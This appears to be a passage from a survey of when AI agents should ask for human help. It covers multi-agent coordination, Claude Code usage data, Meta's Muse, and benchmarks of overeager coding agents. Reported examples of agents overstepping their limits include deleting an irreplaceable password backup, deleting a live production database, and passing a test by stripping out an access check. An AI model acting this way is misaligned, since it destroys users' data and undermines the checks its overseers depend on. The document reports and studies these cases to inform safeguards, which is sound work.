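Wang and colleagues tested the policy on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, small enough to calculate the lowest possible cost. They compared the policy with three simple rules and a second policy that plans each task as if the manager had no other tasks to attend to.

| Policy | Average cost above the minimum | Worst case | Average saving from using the pairwise policy instead |
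|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.9% | – |
| Each task planned alone | 1.2% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 236.2% | 18.2% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% | 30.6% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% | 28.7% |

The savings of 18% to 31% come mostly from weighing searches against questions. Planning each task separately achieves nearly all of them, so coordinating the agents adds little. The three simple rules are weak baselines because they ignore how much a search costs and how likely it is to succeed. Always asking was only 6.3% above the minimum on average when the manager was always available, but 60.1% above it when the manager was available a quarter of the time.

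Coordination matters more when many agents share one person. With three tasks, the pairwise policy saved 0.8% compared with planning each task separately, so a developer with three coding agents would gain little from it. In a separate test with larger sets, the saving rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

The gain comes mainly from additional searches. A successful search helps the agent that makes it and frees the manager to help the other agents. A policy that plans each task alone doesn't account for the second benefit. In sets of four tasks with costly searches and no other work, agents made 1.5 searches on average under that policy, compared with 2.7 under both the pairwise policy and the best possible one.

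### Results with language-model agents

In a second test, GPT-6.1 Sol agents made purchases. Each agent had four suppliers and had to find the cheapest one that could deliver by a deadline the agent didn't know. It first had to separate current price quotes from old ones and drafts, then calculate each supplier's total price. A search returned six documents, at least five of which were decoys, such as an outdated version of the requirement or a supplier's suggestion. A script played the manager and always gave the right deadline.

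Each of the four settings had ten sets of four purchases. Every policy handled all the sets, for a total of 640 purchases across policies. The table shows the average cost per set.

| Manager available | Cost of a search | Pairwise policy | Each task planned alone | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
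| 25% of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| 25% of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

Coordination made the largest difference when the manager was seldom available and searches carried a high penalty. A first search had a 24% chance of success. For an agent with no other work, success would spare the manager an answer, worth 0.5, and the agent an average wait of four periods, worth 4. The search was therefore worth 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08, less than its penalty of 1.5. But if another agent was also waiting, success would let the manager reach that agent four periods sooner on average, raising the search's value to 0.24 × 8.5 = 2.04, more than the penalty.

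In this setting, the average saving per set was 11.2%, with a standard deviation of 27.2 percentage points. With only ten sets, the saving could be due to chance, but 5,000 simulated sets gave an average saving of 9.4%, so the advantage is probably real if the model's assumptions hold.

The runs with language models add little evidence beyond the simulations, because the models made no errors. They chose the right supplier all 640 times, recognized all 91 successful searches and rejected all 276 unsuccessful ones. Differences in cost therefore came only from the policies and the random draws. The instructions also stated exactly which documents were binding, which company records rarely do.

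The agents didn't decide whether to ask, either. The policy did, and it was set up from the start with the information that each task lacked one fact. In HiL-Bench, by contrast, agents often failed to notice that anything was missing, and a program that coordinates questions can't help when no agent thinks to ask one.

### Wrong answers and uncertain probabilities

The model assumes that the manager's answers and the results of successful searches are always right, although people make mistakes and records go out of date. An outdated record could do more harm than a failed search, because the agent would withdraw the question that might have exposed the error. For important facts, an agent could leave its question open and show the manager what it found, but that would use some of the attention that withdrawing the question is meant to save.

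The policy also requires estimates of how likely the records are to contain each fact, how likely a search is to find it, and how often the manager is available. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of errors in these estimates on 144 sets of four tasks. With correct values, the policy's cost was on average 0.10% above the minimum. This average rose to at most 0.74% when they halved the probability that the records contained a fact or raised it by half, lowered the probability of a **successful search** by a quarter, or changed the manager's availability by 20 percentage points, though the cost in one set was 10.3% above the minimum. When the policies used too low an estimate of the manager's availability, planning each task alone did better than the pairwise policy.

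Those errors are moderate compared with the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues measured in agents, so an operator should estimate the probabilities from the results of earlier searches instead of asking the agents. The test also added no errors to the four costs, and an operator may find it harder to estimate the cost of an interruption than the success rate of a search.

Answering a question probably takes more effort when a person has more agents, but the model keeps that effort fixed. One developer whom Long and colleagues interviewed had forgotten an agent's instructions by the time they returned to it. On the other hand, people often answer several questions in one sitting. The second question then waits minutes instead of until the next visit, so sharing a person's attention would delay agents less than in the model. For this case, Wang and colleagues suggest that agents have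 their questions ready when the person sits down.

A simpler form of coordination shows the person which agents are waiting and lets the person decide which to answer first. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that does this and a planner that warns when two agents would edit the same file. In a test, 16 developers completed short coding tasks at a 63% higher rate with the tool than without it. The study doesn't separate the effect of the dashboard from that of the planner. The developers didn't feel significantly more in control of the agents or more successful at redirecting them, so seeing a question sooner may not make it easier to answer well.

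## Coding and phone agents in everyday use

In most experiments so far, researchers wrote the tasks and knew what information was missing. Companies that sell agents have records of ordinary use, where no researcher has chosen what to leave out. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses such records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to compare how often the agent stops to ask something with how often its user interrupts it. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to a later Anthropic report.

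### When Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic sampled 500,000 sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers could not read the conversations for privacy reasons, so Claude rated the complexity of each user's goal and sorted the reasons for stopping. The researchers checked its labels against internal data where they could.

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted it more on complex tasks, but their interruptions rose more slowly than its questions. The table shows the most common reasons for each, from samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. (A turn is the work that the agent does before it hands control back to the user. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds.)

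| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
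| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude asked for facts or a clearer task in only about a third of its stops. The largest group gave the user a choice, which is closer to deferral. Another 23% were about access or approval, and in those cases Claude may have known exactly what to do next.

Some of the interruptions in the first row are probably missed support that the user happened to notice. For example, if a user stops the agent to say that the project uses a different database, the agent could have asked about it first. Other interruptions correct plain mistakes that no question would have prevented. The published categories don't separate these two kinds of interruption.

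Anthropic takes the rise in questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needlessly. Complex tasks also contain more choices to ask about, so an agent that asked about a random tenth of its choices would ask more questions on complex tasks even if it couldn't tell which choices it was likely to get wrong.

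### How supervision changes with experience

By default, Claude Code needs the user's approval for each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of their sessions, and those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

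This may be right, but the figures compare different people. The approval data cover only users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. They may also give it harder tasks, which would cause more interruptions however they supervised it.

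Anthropic found that people supervised complex work less than simple work in other companies' products too. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls through its programming interface, a person was involved in some way in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

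### Measuring whether a question helped

Usage logs record only what happened. If Claude asks which database to use and then finishes the task, the log doesn't contain the program it would have written without the answer, so nobody can tell from the log whether the question helped.

Comparing sessions that had questions with sessions that had none doesn't solve this, because agents ask more on hard tasks. Suppose that in 1,000 sessions, a question raises the success rate from 90% to 95% on simple tasks and from 40% to 60% on hard ones:

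| Tasks | Sessions with a question | Success with a question | Sessions without | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 80 | 95% | 720 | 90% |
| Hard | 100 | 60% | 100 | 40% |
| All | 180 | 76% | 820 | 84% |

Overall, sessions with questions succeed less often, even though questions helped on both simple and hard tasks. Comparing simple and hard tasks separately corrects the error here, but only because the example has no other differences. In real sessions, the agent may ask about tasks that look unusually difficult for their level of complexity.

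According to Anthropic's figures for its own staff, the number of times people stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The models and the product were improving over those months, and a better agent needs less help, so the figures don't show that the earlier interventions did harm.

Errors that nobody notices also don't show up in logs. If an agent guesses wrong and the user accepts the result, the session looks as if the agent succeeded and needed no support.

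An experiment can answer the question by running the same task with and without the user's help. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this with incomplete coding requests in *Ambig-SWE* and found that interaction with the user improved performance by up to 74%. A company could run a similar test in its product. For a small random share of the agent's questions, a copy of the agent could continue with its best guess while the user answers, and the company could then compare the two programs. To also find cases where help would have been useful but the agent didn't ask for it, the agent would have to ask occasionally when it would normally go ahead, as SOS does with its random calls.

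### Human callers for Meta's Muse

Meta's assistant app Muse, which came out in September 2026, can phone US businesses to book a haircut, check whether an item is in stock or collect quotes. In a test with half of its employees, Meta had contractors make some of these calls, according to the Reuters report *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse* (Paul, 2026). One employee had complained that an insurance company kept hanging up when it heard that the caller was an AI.

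The contractor made the whole call, so this was deferral rather than ordinary support. The reason also differed from those in the earlier experiments. Muse may have known exactly what to ask the insurance company, but the company would not talk to it. More information from the user would not have changed that, so a policy based on the agent's confidence in its own plan would not have called for help.

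A Meta vice president wrote in an internal post that in some tests, human callers could bring the success rate to between 95% and 98%, compared with a "lower percentage" for AI calls. Without the AI figure, readers can't tell how much the contractors added. It would be 5 to 8 percentage points if Muse alone completed 90% of its calls, but 35 to 38 if it completed 60%. Paul's account also omits the number of calls, what counted as success, and whether people and Muse made the same kinds of call.

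#### The privacy objections

Employees objected that contractors could receive sensitive information by accident. One wrote that Meta was "one bug away" from leaking unnecessary details to human callers. Meta had promoted Muse partly for its security, which included a separate virtual computer for each user's agent, and critics thought the test undercut that promise. Another employee, who had asked Muse to negotiate a cable bill, read in the transcript that the contractor had made a racist reference.

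Meta also did not always tell testers beforehand that a person would make their call, according to Digital Trends' *Meta’s Muse says it’s AI*, which summarizes Koebler (2026), *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*. The vice president admitted starting without proper disclosure "was a miss" and wrote that Meta had withdrawn the feature for now. A spokesperson described the employees' response as overwhelmingly positive and said any public version would come with proper disclosures.

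The formulas in the first section can include loss of privacy among the downsides of support. Suppose a completed call is worth 10 points, and a contractor raises the chance of completing it from 70% to 96%, an expected gain of 2.6 points. If the user would give up 0.5 points to keep a haircut appointment private and 5 points to keep a medical one private, Muse should hand over the haircut call but not the medical one. Only the user knows those values, so the agent would have to ask before handing over a call.

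Hidden human helpers also make an agent hard to evaluate. Meta's earlier assistant, M, ran in Facebook Messenger about a decade ago, and press reports later estimated that people had done around 70% of its tasks. Anyone who judged M by its results would have greatly overestimated the software. In November 2026, Meta opened Muse's phone calls to paying subscribers. Engadget's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* describes one call in which Muse waited on hold for 15 minutes to find out a Volvo dealership's next free appointment, but does not mention whether people still make any of the calls.

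### Knowing how to act but lacking permission

An agent can have all the information it needs and still lack the authority to act. Missing information usually exists somewhere, so the agent may be able to find it in a file, but permission may not exist until someone authorized to give it does so. For example, a company may require a second signature on every large payment, even if the accountant never makes a mistake.

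In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stay within what the user has authorized. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are clearly junk, two belong to the project, and the fifth is an old backup with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. In the paper's illustration, three of four commercial and open agents deleted the backup. In another scenario, the user asks for a fix to a failing test that checks access to an administrator page. Claude Code made the test pass by replacing the access check with a comment.

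#### Removing the statement of consent

Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of each of 76 scenarios, identical except that one included a section headed "Scope of consent", which stated what the agent was allowed to do. They ran three models in Claude Code and used fixed rules to check each run for actions outside the allowed scope. The table shows the share of scenarios with at least one such action.

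| Model running in Claude Code | With the statement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% (0 of 76) | 17.1% (13 of 76) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% (3 of 76) | 21.1% (16 of 76) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% (3 of 76) | 15.8% (12 of 76) |

Qu and colleagues conclude that when a test spells out the limits, it measures how well an agent follows a list rather than how well the agent infers what the user would allow. The same result suggests that writing the limits down is an easy precaution for operators.

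The precaution may help less than the table suggests. In a larger set of 500 scenarios, which also varied the wording, the files and other features, GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of the scenarios without stated limits and 11.8% of those with them. MiniMax-M2.7 overstepped in 13.2% and 10.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Varying other features at random doesn't by itself shrink an average effect, so the 76 scenarios, which Qu and colleagues picked by hand, were probably unusually sensitive to whether limits were stated. Results from the small set were also unstable. MiniMax-M2.7's rate without stated limits was 6.6% in a second version of the test, instead of 21.1%.

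#### The software around the model

On the 500 scenarios, the choice of agent software mattered more than the choice of model:

| Software | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

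OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, overstepped least yet still completed the most tasks. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenHands asking the user whether to continue. But asking may not be the whole explanation, because they had turned off the confirmation prompts in all four products, which also differ in their instructions and tools.

The true rates are probably somewhat lower than those in the table. Two people reviewed 50 runs and agreed with only 19 of the 25 violations the rules had flagged. They found none that the rules had missed. All six false alarms came from one type of scenario.

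### Danger without a missing fact

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* separates two reasons to check with the user, an unclear request and a dangerous action. It uses 69 routine tasks in running software systems, such as deleting old branches of a project, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each task has 32 wordings, which combine four levels of clarity about the action, four about its target, and two levels of possible damage. This gives 2,208 requests in total. The clearest wording leaves nothing out. The system and the correct action stay the same across all 32 wordings of a task, and software compares the system before and after each run to see what the agent changed.

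The researchers tested five combinations of model and agent software. The agents often didn't act. When they did, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of those runs, which is 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. They asked the user a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of all runs, depending on the combination.

When the request named the exact target, 67.9% of the agents' actions were correct and stayed within bounds, compared with 8.6% for the vaguest targets. The agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but they acted on almost the same share of requests about contained systems (65.5%) as about shared or live ones (64.0%).

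The researchers suggest that an unclear target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, such as which branch to delete, while danger alone does not mean that the agent is missing any information. If so, these agents ask mainly to get information. When the target is clear and the action is dangerous, the remaining reason to ask is to confirm that the user accepts the consequences.

A more favorable explanation is that agents may have inspected the system and found no sign of the greater risk, since only the wording changed between the two levels of danger. The models were also small or fairly old, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, and ran with confirmation prompts turned off.

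Newer models seem to overstep only slightly in more ordinary work. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions and had a language model continue each one in the user's role. Across 900 continuations, three recent models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 for overreach on a scale from 1 to 10, and about seven in ten continuations got the lowest score. Some of the overreach came from treating questions as instructions. For example, an agent may start rewriting a program when the user only asked why it was slow. Kimi K3 made this mistake about twice as often as the next model.

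### Which actions to confirm

The simplest safeguard is for the software around the model to require a person's approval. Claude Code asks for approval before it runs commands, edits files or reads files outside the starting folder, according to the AI Agent Index's page on *Claude Code*. These prompts appear however confident the model is. But *Coding Agents Are Guessing* cites a figure from Anthropic that users approve 93% of them. People who approve nearly everything may stop reading the prompts, which would then waste attention that may already be divided among several agents.

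An agent could instead ask for approval only before actions it can't undo. The threshold for a perfect helper supports this. If a wrong deletion is a thousand times as bad as a question, an agent should delete without asking only when it is more than 99.9% sure the user would agree. If it can restore the file in a minute, it can act when it is much less sure.

Such a rule might not require many questions. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible, which would mean one confirmation in every 125 calls. The agent would still have to recognize those calls, which can be difficult. Deleting a backup of passwords, for example, is irreversible only if no other copy exists, and the agent may not have checked.

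How often agents overstep also depends on the type of system. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, agents went beyond the necessary scope in 60% of runs on tasks involving deployment and network traffic, and in 77% on tasks involving shared infrastructure and monitoring. On the other seven kinds of task, the share was at most 38%. An operator could therefore let an agent work freely in its own copy of a project but require approval for anything that affects the live service, a boundary that doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. In 2026, a coding agent working in a test environment for the company PocketOS deleted the company's live database and its backups. Permissions that limited the agent to the test environment would have prevented this.

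### Developers' rules for their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 version distinguishes mistakes about what the user wants from mistakes in carrying out a task the model has understood (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid the first kind, the model should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". To limit the second, it should control side effects, express uncertainty and stay within bounds.

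However, the model should not ask about everything. In a separate explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI writes that it expects a model working as an agent to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its real-world effects.

Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same. It also argues against laws or standards requiring a person to approve every action, because such rules would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer. It prefers that people be able to monitor an agent and step in when needed.

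For the folder with five files, OpenAI's two principles support the same behavior. The user didn't specify which files count as junk, and the agent can fill in that detail for the temporary files, where a mistake would do little harm. Deleting the password backup would mean assuming what the user wants and could do lasting damage, so the agent should leave it in place and ask.
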